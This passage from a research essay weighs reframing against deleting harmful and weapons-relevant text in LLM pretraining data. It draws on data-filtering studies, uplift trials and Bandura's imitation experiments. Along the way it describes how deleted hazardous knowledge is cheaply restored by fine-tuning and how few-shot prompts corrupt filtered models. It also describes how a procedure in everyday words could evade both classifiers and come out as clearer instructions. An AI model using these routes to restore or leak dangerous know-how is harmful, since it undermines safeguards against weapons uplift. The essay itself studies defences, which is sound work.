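- neutral descriptions of what southerners say
- the same descriptions with an explanation of why it is false and cruel
- the same descriptions, but with AI assistants as the ones who say it

Each model would need the same three tests before and after post-training. The researchers would ask it to identify the prejudice in new texts, ask it to write like a southerner, and ask it innocent questions about the island to see whether it insulted anyone unprompted. If descriptions of other people don't teach an assistant to imitate them, training on the neutral descriptions should improve the first two results and leave the third about the same as for a model whose training data never mentioned the island. If the model trained on neutral descriptions began to use the insult unprompted, and the one trained on explanations did so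 just as often, that would seriously weaken the case for reframing hate speech.

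## Why does reframing leave weapons-relevant know-how in place?

Reframing a dangerous manual changes its stance but keeps its facts, so the manual stays just as useful. Technical instructions, like those for opening the padlock, work in any tone. An insult like "saltback" is different because its harm comes from the speaker's contempt, which a rewriter can remove. A model's knowledge also depends on which pages the developer sends to the rewriter, how many versions of a fact the model reads, and what the rest of the training data reveals.

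### A boast and a warning about soap

Making soap at home is harmless apart from the risk of burns. A boastful post about it might read:

> Only mugs buy soap. 128 grams of lye goes into 300 grams of cold water (always lye into water), then the mixture goes into a kilo of olive oil and is stirred till it's thick. After six weeks on a shelf, it beats anything in the shops.

A rewriter with instructions to keep the facts and add warnings might produce this:

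> Making soap at home can injure people because lye burns skin and eyes. Soap makers dissolve 128 grams of lye in 300 grams of cold water. They add the lye to the water, since pouring water onto lye can make the water boil and spit. They stir the solution into a kilogram of olive oil until it thickens, and leave the bars for six weeks because fresh soap can irritate the skin. Nobody should copy this without training.

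Information theory gives a precise way to compare the two. Let T be the technical content, here the correct recipe, and D the document. The entropy H(T) is the reader's uncertainty about the recipe before reading, in bits. With n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n. The mutual information between T and D is the amount of uncertainty that the document removes:

I(T; D) = H(T) − H(T | D)

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that 16 amounts of lye, two orders of mixing and eight waiting times are equally likely. Then H(T) = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 bits. A reader who trusts either text has no uncertainty left, so the mutual information is 8 bits both before and after the rewriting, even though the stance changed completely.

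If the rewriter works only from the document, its output R can't tell a reader more about T than the document did:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; D)

This is called the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal when the rewriter keeps all the document's information about T, which is what a developer asks for by saying "preserve the facts."

The inequality may not hold for real rewriters, because they are language models with their own knowledge and could correct an error in the original or fill a gap. Explaining a danger also tends to bring in technical detail. The boast includes only the fact that lye goes into water, while the lesson adds what happens if someone adds water to lye. That detail is useful safety advice in a soap recipe, but a similar detail in a dangerous procedure could help the reader avoid a failed attempt.

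### Dangerous facts in polite prose

Reframing affects only the pages that a classifier picks out. The scale that Maini and colleagues used to pick them mostly measures offensiveness and suitability for children, though it also counts mentions of weapons and instructions for harmful acts. A journal article on a technique with legitimate uses, written in polite prose with no mention of a weapon, fits the description of a score of 0, so it would enter the training data unchanged.

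The phrase list that Maini and colleagues used to count harmful text has the same limitation. Its weapons entries mostly name a weapon or refer to plans for one, so an article on the underlying science may contain none of them.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous knowledge usually looks innocent. WMDP is a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, reports that classifiers generally don't treat WMDP questions as harmful queries and that many of the questions concern benign specialist knowledge. The researchers had to add malicious contexts to the questions to use them to study harmful requests. If questions chosen for their link to dangerous work don't look harmful, textbook passages that answer them probably don't either. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the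 dangerous knowledge on the web is in text of this kind.

The method in *Safety Pretraining* would therefore treat three kinds of page very differently:

| Page | Likely score | Treatment | Technical content afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article on a technique with both peaceful and harmful uses | 0 | None | All of it remains |
| News story that mentions a weapon without details | 3 | Rewriting | There was little to begin with |
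| Open instructions for a harmful act | 5 | Replacement by a refusal and a moral lesson | Most of it is probably gone from this page |

In principle, then, detailed know-how is rarely rewritten. Detailed pages either look harmless and stay as they are, or look so harmful that the software replaces them with something else. But the classifiers make mistakes. On a test set that GPT-4o-mini had labelled, they gave a score of 3 or more to only 75% of the pages that should have received one. Some pages of real instructions may therefore score too low and reach the rewriter, and how much know-how remains in them depends on how much detail the rewriter keeps.

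### Why several versions are easier to recall

Mutual information measures how much an ideal reader could learn from a text. A language model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to use the information in it, but rewriting the text can make that information usable.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that stated six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers pretrained small models on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half.

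| Biographies per person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | About 41% |
| Five, with different wording and sentence order | 96.6% |

The model that had seen one biography per person had memorised the text almost word for word, but it answered few questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came first in the biography. Larger models, more training and different fine-tuning settings didn't help.

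Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probes could rarely detect a person's employer in its activations before the word just preceding the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works here" rather than "Anya works here", so a question that gave only Anya's name lacked the other details the model relied on. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes could detect all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Varying the wording and order had made the name the only reliable clue, so the model associated the facts with the name.

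The benefit extended to people with only one biography. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the single-biography group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the added text had to resemble the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important data for this reason, and note that a small model can do the rewriting even if it hasn't learned the facts. A developer who reframes a rare and dangerous fact as a podcast, a textbook chapter and a classroom script would be following their advice unintentionally. The model could then be able to answer a question about the fact, whereas training on the original manual might only have enabled it to recite a passage when prompted with the opening words.

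This applies less directly to *Safety Pretraining*, which rewrote each page in only one style and so produced one new text per page. A fact was presented in several ways only if it appeared on more than one page, and those pages probably varied already. Developers who generate several rewrites of each page, or who keep the original alongside the rewrite, face a greater risk.

Some of the styles might help recall even with one version per page. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li included questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half after seeing one biography of each person. Conversations where a child asks and a parent answers look a little like those question-and-answer pairs, but nobody seems to have tested whether they have the same effect.

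The models in these experiments had between 124 and 682 million parameters, and each fact was a single item attached to a name. A model might store a procedure differently, because its steps depend on each other. The figures show that rewriting can turn memorised text into usable knowledge, but not how often it would do so for technical know-how.

### Facts that no page states

A rewriter could remove a fact from every page that states it and still leave the model able to work it out. Each of many documents may say very little about T, so that every I(T; Dᵢ) is small, while all of them together settle it:

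I(T; D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ) ≈ H(T)

For example, anyone with a globe can find a city from its distances to three others, even if no single statement names it. If the city is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle. A distance from a second city usually leaves two points, and a distance from a third leaves one.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can do this with facts that it reads separately in training. They gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, random labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city, giving its approximate distance and direction from known places. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby place would reveal the answer. When asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time without writing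 out any reasoning. It could also often distinguish a typical food of the labelled city from foods of neighbouring countries.

The model appears to have made the inference during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, without training it on them, and asked for an immediate answer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

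GPT-3.5 did worse on other tasks. After training on the mixed outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions, it identified the pair more often than chance, but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex inferences.

That judgment concerned models that are now several generations old, and the few later results are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reversed the direction of inference by training models first on descriptions of invented chatbots and then on examples of a chatbot's replies. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the replies for some behaviours but not for others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a related finding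 by Betley and colleagues that models trained only to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky.

All these experiments used fine-tuning data designed to imply a specific hidden answer. Pretraining data is far messier, and a missing technical detail may not follow from anything else in it. However, the experiments with hidden cities did not let the model reason in writing. A current model can combine the facts it remembers step by step before it answers, so it may not need to have connected them during training.

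Scattered evidence is a problem for both deletion and reframing, and a bigger one for reframing if the rewritten pages still contain some of the evidence.

### What a script for children leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the rewriter keeps the technical details, but the prompts in *Safety Pretraining* give some reason to doubt this. They ask for a podcast, a talk or a children's video for an audience aged about twelve, and few such scripts contain exact quantities. Several prompts tell the rewriter to retain every core idea and, in the same sentence, to remove or rephrase harmful content. A precise step in a dangerous procedure also seems unlikely to meet the rule that every sentence be safe by itself. A rewriter that followed these instructions would therefore remove such steps while keeping the ideas behind them.

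A children's version of the soap recipe might be:

> Soap makers mix oil with lye, a strong chemical that can hurt your skin. They always add the lye to the water, never the other way round. Then they wait several weeks.

The text still gives the order of mixing, which is 1 bit, and "several weeks" gives another if it rules out half of the eight waiting times. The amount of lye is missing, so only 2 of the original 8 bits remain, and nobody could make good soap from the text. This kind of reframing is partial deletion, because it removes the data but leaves what Bostrom would call the idea hazard, which may be enough for somebody who already knows the field.

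Partial deletion of this kind is haphazard, because it depends on the random choice of style and on how literally the rewriter follows each instruction. It also works badly for facts that appear on many pages. If a rewriter drops a detail from each page independently with probability p, the detail disappears from all n pages with probability pⁿ. With p = 75%, that probability is 24% for a detail on five pages and 6% for one on ten. The model may then learn the detail from the pages that still contain it.

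Language models told to preserve a text's content while rewriting it don't always do so. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test set of texts about self-harm, includes forum posts that models adapted to other settings, such as a chat with a counsellor. The models were told to change the voice and form but preserve the facts, the emotional direction and the level of risk. Two of the researchers reviewed 180 rewrites each and estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve the severity of the original. That figure can't be applied to technical text, because severity is very different from a list of quantities. But if technical details fared similarly, about nine in ten would survive this kind of rewriting, far too many for a developer who hoped it would remove them.

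Finding out whether a trained model keeps or loses dangerous knowledge requires testing, and Maini and colleagues report no score on such a test. Other researchers don't seem to have published a comparison of scores before and after reframing either, though one may exist. The closest result comes from an experiment with invented drugs by Li, Tang and colleagues, in which models trained on rewritten warnings revealed more harmful facts than models trained without the statements.

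Tests of general knowledge are a poor substitute for tests of hazardous knowledge. The small fall in the TriviaQA score after rewriting is consistent with some loss of detail, but TriviaQA only tests trivia. The models were also too small to be very informative about dangerous knowledge. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so all of them would probably have shown almost no hazardous expertise if tested for it.

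Researchers could start with a test that requires no training. They could write questions about the quantities, conditions and order of steps in a set of harmless technical pages, then have people or a model answer them from the original pages and again from the rewritten ones. The fall in accuracy would show roughly how much of I(T; D) the rewriter had destroyed. They could then pretrain models of a reasonable size on each version, using invented crafts so that no other page could supply the answers. If the rewritten pages had lost their details and the models still answered well, the models must have inferred the answers from elsewhere in the data. If the pages had kept their details, the comparison would show whether rewriting made those details easier to recall.

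### From the page to the laboratory

Even complete instructions don't make a reader competent. A soap maker has to recognise when the mixture is thick enough, and "stir till it's thick" doesn't fully convey how that looks. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. Ryle would have expected it to require practice. If dangerous procedures depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that reframing leaves in place is less useful than the information argument suggests.

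The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They had to complete five tasks that stood in for dual-use work with viruses, and received goals and safety training but no methods. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use language models, which were the leading ones of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off.

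Only nine people completed the three core tasks. Four of them were among the 77 with language models (5.2%) and five among the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models did do better on the core task that most people managed, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

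Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey skills such as judging the health of cells by eye better than text does. That fits the idea that text provides only part of what a novice needs. But missing tacit skill can't explain all the failures, because the models also got explicit facts wrong. They frequently recommended the wrong supplies for a task that called for detailed analysis and exact choices. A better-informed model would remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

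The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished the core tasks that, if models had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, so the tasks were much harder than they expected. In some respects, though, the setting was easier than real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The control group could use the whole internet, so the trial measured what models added to the web, not what a person could do with no technical text at all.

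Its models are also more than a year old. Newer models are considerably more capable, and no laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested them yet. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Text helps much more when the task is also done in text. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. But the models gave no clear benefit on a long written virology test.

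Neither study measured how much language models help trained specialists. A specialist already has the manual skills the novices lacked, can tell when a model is wrong, and may be missing only a quantity or a condition. A single exact figure in a cautionary lesson could therefore help a specialist more than all the assistance the novices received helped them.

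## What does deleting technical material achieve that reframing does not?

If the developer deletes every page that contains an exact figure, a rewriter can't repeat that figure in a cautionary lesson. But deletion protects people only if the trained model lacks the knowledge and restoring it is difficult.

### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after deleting text relevant to biological threats. To sort about 410 million web documents, they first had a language model extract 6,178 specialist terms from some 15,000 papers on sensitive topics in biology. They kept the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, and used a small classifier to decide which of the rest to delete. The whole procedure added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

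Word lists work better for technical material than for hate speech, because technical writers use terms that rarely appear elsewhere, while people can be hateful in ordinary words. This list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. To help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other formats, the researchers also trained it on versions of the papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, which are much the same formats that reframing produces.

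The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

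| Method of deletion | Biology questions, options visible | Biology questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list alone at first, with the classifier added for the last stage of pretraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The models trained without the material did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible, they beat guessing by roughly half as much as the ordinary model did, and some of that margin may come from clues in the wording of the answers. The rise in general ability is probably not a real benefit of deletion, because most of it comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

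O'Brien and colleagues also had a model replace the facts in the dangerous papers with false ones, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear improvement over deletion alone, and the models often scored higher on the biology questions than they would have without the false papers. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit clues in the test. The experiment doesn't test reframing, because it changed the papers' facts and not their stance. But it does suggest that rewritten text on a deleted subject can work against the deletion even if it contains no correct details.

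Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding dangerous documents, ranging from a list of names to a large model that applied written rules. The large model did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but cost too much to run on all the pretraining data. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

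These scores come from machine-written answers to exam questions, and they poorly predicted performance on real pretraining data. When the large model checked the small classifier's decisions, the language model trained on the remaining data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on all the data. The researchers therefore used the small classifier alone.

They then pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with deletion and one without. Deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. The result is encouraging but small, partly because the model trained without deletion knew little of the material to begin with.

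### Whether the knowledge comes back

Benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as training on school mathematics did in *Safety Pretraining*, but it shouldn't restore facts that the model never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles, those originally trained without the dangerous papers did no better on the biology questions. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

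The researchers then tested an attack by training the models on the deleted papers. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The models originally trained without the papers resisted much better over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, although the researchers concede that this is little training in absolute terms. They expect that an attacker would find good data harder to obtain than computing power, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

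Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had the papers could reverse the deletion in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing power.

Their own experiment used protein language models, which treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to fill in missing ones. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put the mutations in the same order. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose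 by 0.20 for models trained with them but only 0.07 for models trained without them. On other proteins, it rose by 0.23 for both. Deletion therefore had a larger effect on larger models, and the effect was largely limited to viral proteins.

However, further training on the deleted proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the researchers' prices, matching the ordinary model at predicting missing letters cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. The larger models learned faster from each example but had more lost performance to recover. The cost might become an obstacle for very large models if the trend continued, but three sizes are too few to predict that. The researchers could also afford only one training run per model.

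The effect of deletion varied a good deal between virus families. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting missing letters, and performance on mutations in some other families hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average could believe that deletion had removed a dangerous ability when it had mostly removed a different one.

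The results for text are harder to reconcile. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, also found that deletion works better in larger models. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When the researchers removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

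In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment and measured how quickly the knowledge returned. A model with a billion parameters, trained without the most medical fifth of the data, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an ordinary model, roughly 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The amount needed did not increase with model size, although it had for proteins.

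The two figures measure different things. Most words in a medical paper are not medical facts, so a model may catch up at predicting papers by learning their style, whereas answering a hard question requires the fact itself. The 100,000-token figure therefore probably exaggerates how fast knowledge returns, but it is still a reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general measure of how durable deletion is.

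Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make deletion last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted documents. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with deletion alone. That is still very little text for anyone who can fine-tune a model.

### Supplied text and shared science

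A model trained without a technical document can still explain it when a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology papers. Models trained without such papers also did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Deletion had removed facts but left the general ability to read, which developers would want to keep.

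An AI agent that can search the web could find such text. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. It may add more if the person couldn't understand the text without help. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

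The second limit is that dangerous and legitimate science overlap. A random sample of the word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccines" and "bioinformatics", and using the list alone removed more than 8% of all documents. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive deletion did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. One of the models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which had a field deleted from its training data, told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Confident false answers are useful against someone trying to make a weapon, but they also mislead patients who need accurate information.

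Developers could give the knowledge back to people they trust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database that the model may consult only for approved users, which would make the model's ability to use supplied text an advantage. A developer could also train the missing material back into a second version of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a third method, which stores knowledge of sensitive fields in separate modules during pretraining so that the developer can remove or restore it. The resulting models behaved much like models trained on data without those fields, and the developer needed only one training run. All three methods require the developer to keep control of the full model.

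Deletion is also useful to censors. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same techniques can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who alters public data this way can also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing.

### Facts and tendencies

Deleting scientific papers from the training data kept models from learning the science, but training only on safe pages made Maini and colleagues' model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be toxic or compliant without precise knowledge, and may need to see harmful behaviour in training to resist it. Scientific facts, they suggest, are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn them.

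They tested the first half of this idea by attacking two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data without harmful text. The model trained without harmful text was only slightly harder to corrupt through fine-tuning, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the explanation, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that large models may behave differently.

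Deletion can also change tendencies, at least before post-training. Longpre and colleagues roughly halved toxic output by deleting toxic pages, and Tice and colleagues made base models choose fewer misaligned actions by deleting discussion of AI. Nor is deleted knowledge always hard to restore. In the protein experiment, restoring it cost less than $80. Still, an attacker seems to have to supply more to restore knowledge than to restore a tendency. A few examples in a prompt may restore a tendency, but restoring knowledge requires the knowledge itself, either in the prompt or in suitable training documents.

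Deleting technical material can remove details that a model would be unlikely to guess. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each with four plausible options, and only one sequence works. A model that knows the subject in general but none of the correct choices has about a one in a million chance of guessing the sequence (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). By contrast, thousands of different sentences would work as an insult, and a model can build most of them from words it learned in recipes and football reports, so deleting every insult on the web would leave nearly all of those words in place.

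*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses a similar argument to explain why its models could easily learn to refuse medical questions. The models only had to distinguish words they had seen in training from words they hadn't. Toxic text is harder to detect because it mostly consists of familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement. If this explanation is right, the models should be poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, and the researchers found that they were. A developer could therefore teach them to refuse the whole field but probably not just the dangerous part of it.

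How well deletion works may therefore depend on how widely the material is spread through the training data, not on whether it teaches knowledge or a tendency. A coded extremist phrase is part of an offensive style, but it is as rare and specific as a technical fact, so deletion should work well on it. The general principles of chemistry are knowledge, but they appear in so many textbooks that deleting them would ruin the model. Material can also be more widespread than it seems. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English training data, because English writers occasionally quote French.

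Results from the protein models support the idea that specific knowledge needs specific data. When Maiwald and colleagues deleted only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had not made up for the missing data by learning from related families. But further training on permitted proteins, with laboratory measurements attached, recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations, so some of what looks like specific knowledge is evidently general skill.

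### Deleting the details and reframing the rest

If deletion suits rare technical details and reframing suits voice and stance, a developer could use both. With the boastful soap recipe, the developer would first remove the amount of lye and then have a rewriter replace the sneer about people who buy soap. The order matters because a rewriter that sees the amount may keep it. *Generative Data Refinement* presents the preservation of useful information as a strength of rewriting, which it is for most abusive text, but in a dangerous procedure the useful information is what makes the text harmful.

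| Material | Treatment | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, conditions and steps of a dangerous procedure | Delete | Someone can supply them in a prompt or through further training |
| Abuse, threats and boasts about crime | Reframe | A hostile prompt can bring the voice back |
| Scam messages | Reframe | The model can still write one on request |
| Science with both peaceful and dangerous uses | Delete from the public model and restore for approved users | Other legitimate users lose it |
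| News reports, judgments and histories | Keep | The model still learns any abuse they quote |

One argument for combining deletion with reframing is that they fail in different situations. If a user pastes a dangerous paper into the prompt, deletion offers no protection and only the model's tendency to refuse remains. Deletion helps when a user gets round the refusals, because a model trained without the details has little to reveal, while a model trained on reframed text without deletion may know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found this kind of benefit when they combined deletion with circuit breaking. When the prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers, models with both safeguards answered fewer of the biology questions correctly than models with deletion alone. They also resisted text supplied in the prompt. But reframing might add much less protection than circuit breaking,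 which acts directly on the model's activations.

The refusal experiments with medical questions offer some support for removing details from within a page rather than whole documents. Models trained with only the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

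No one seems to have published a test of the full combination, and it could disappoint. Training on the papers with false facts made some models better at the biology questions, so training on harmless lessons about a deleted subject might do the same. A rewriter may also know the missing detail and put it back. Developers could reduce this risk by running the technical classifier again on the rewritten pages. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* should handle them well because its training included lectures and exams.

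Combining deletion with reframing also depends on two classifiers, and a page that should be deleted can be rewritten instead. Suppose a forum post contains both insults and a working procedure in everyday words. A word list of specialist terms would miss the procedure, but the toxicity classifier would flag the insults, and the post would go to the rewriter with every step intact. The rewriter would then remove the insults and leave a clear, polite set of instructions that is easier to read than the original post.

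## What do studies of human imitation and media violence suggest?

Parents and teachers face a choice much like a developer's. They can hide a painful subject from a child, let the child come across it alone, or explain it. Maini and colleagues justify their method partly by this comparison. They write that children first meet violence, injustice and discrimination in supervised places such as homes and classrooms, where adults put the ethics first. They liken training on safe pages to sheltering a young child, rewritten pages to a classroom discussion, and refusals to learning to set boundaries with others.

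The comparison inspired the method, but it isn't evidence that the method works. But psychologists have spent more than sixty years studying what people pick up from watching and reading about bad behaviour, so we can check whether disapproval and explanation affect people as the comparison assumes. The findings apply to language models only if the models are enough like people, which is a separate question.

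### Children and the Bobo doll

The psychologist Albert Bandura ran the best-known experiments at Stanford University in the early 1960s. The first involved 72 nursery-school children aged three to five. A third of them watched an adult punch a large inflatable clown called a Bobo doll, hit it with a mallet and shout things like "Sock him". Another third watched an adult play quietly with other toys, and the rest watched no adult. The experimenters then annoyed every child by taking away some attractive toys, and observed each child for 20 minutes in a room with a Bobo doll.

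Children who had seen the attack were more aggressive and repeated many of the adult's actions and phrases. Those who had seen the quiet adult showed less non-imitative aggression than those who had seen no adult. In a follow-up with 96 children, filmed attacks by an adult and by someone dressed as a cartoon cat had about as much effect as a live attack.

Bandura's 1965 experiment matters most for rewriting. He showed 66 children, half of them girls, a film of an adult attacking the doll, with one of three endings. In one, a second adult praised the attacker and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called him a bully and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happened to him.

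Each child then had ten minutes alone with a doll and other toys. The children who had seen the punishment imitated the attacker much less than the others did, and the difference was especially large among girls. Children who had seen the attacker praised imitated about as much as those who had seen no consequence.

The experimenters then asked every child to show them what the man in the film had done, and offered juice and stickers for each action the child could reproduce. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* reports that the three groups now performed equally well. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the attack as thoroughly as the rest but had held back from copying it. A Macmillan textbook adds that the children in general had learned more than they showed when left alone, so even those who had seen the attacker praised had not shown everything they learned.

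### Acquiring a behaviour and performing it

Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, distinguished acquiring a behaviour from performing it. He pointed out that if a person has watched someone else walk through a maze, we can find out whether they have learned it just by asking them for the sequence of left and right turns. Whether people perform what they have learned depends heavily on what they expect to happen to them if they do.

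Acquisition corresponds closely to capability, and performance to propensity. The ten minutes of free play measured propensity, and the juice and stickers were an attempt to elicit capability. The film's ending changed the children's propensity to imitate but not their capability. A researcher who had stopped after free play would have concluded that the children had learned little from the punished attacker. Treating a low toxicity score as proof that a model can't write abuse is the same mistake.

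The 1965 study had 22 children in each group, so it could easily have missed a small difference in what they had learned. A child who acts out a film because an adult asks and offers stickers is also showing good memory and cooperation, which are very different from wanting to hurt someone.

Critics have questioned the whole series of experiments. The children were hitting a Bobo doll, a toy made to be hit, within minutes of seeing an adult do it. In a later study, children who were new to the doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the adult as those who were familiar with it, which suggests that novelty explains a good deal of the effect. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, argue that the children may have felt threatened by strange adults who lost control in a strange room, and copied the aggressor to feel less helpless.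 They concede that no research data support this interpretation. But if the children acted partly out of fear or frustration, their behaviour is weaker evidence about how people learn from examples in calmer conditions, and weaker still about language models, which presumably feel neither emotion.

Explaining an act can also help people learn it. Bandura divided learning from others into four processes: paying attention, remembering, having the skills to reproduce the behaviour, and having a reason to do so. Describing what they have seen in words helps people remember it. For example, people who memorise a route as "right, left, right, right, left" will usually recall it better than those who rely on a mental picture. Bandura reports experiments in which children and adults who described or labelled an action learned it better than those who only watched. A lesson that clearly explains how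 a scam works may therefore help pupils learn the method, even while making them less inclined to use it.

Bandura held that people can learn from verbal descriptions as well as live examples, as they do when they assemble a machine from a manual. The third process limits this, because people can combine component skills they already have into something new, but have to practise any they lack. The phishing experiments suggested something similar about language models, which already had nearly all the components of a fraudulent email.

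### How closely the film resembles a rewritten page

All of the children in Bandura's 1965 study watched the full attack, and only the ending varied, so none of them received anything quite like a reframed document. The nearest equivalent to what they saw is a web page that reprints a scam message word for word and then reports that the sender went to prison. A page that describes the scam without reprinting it would be like telling a child, "A man hit a doll and got into trouble," and the study had no such group. The results therefore suggest that disapproval alone doesn't remove the ability to imitate an act when the full demonstration is included, but they don't show what children would have learned from a description.

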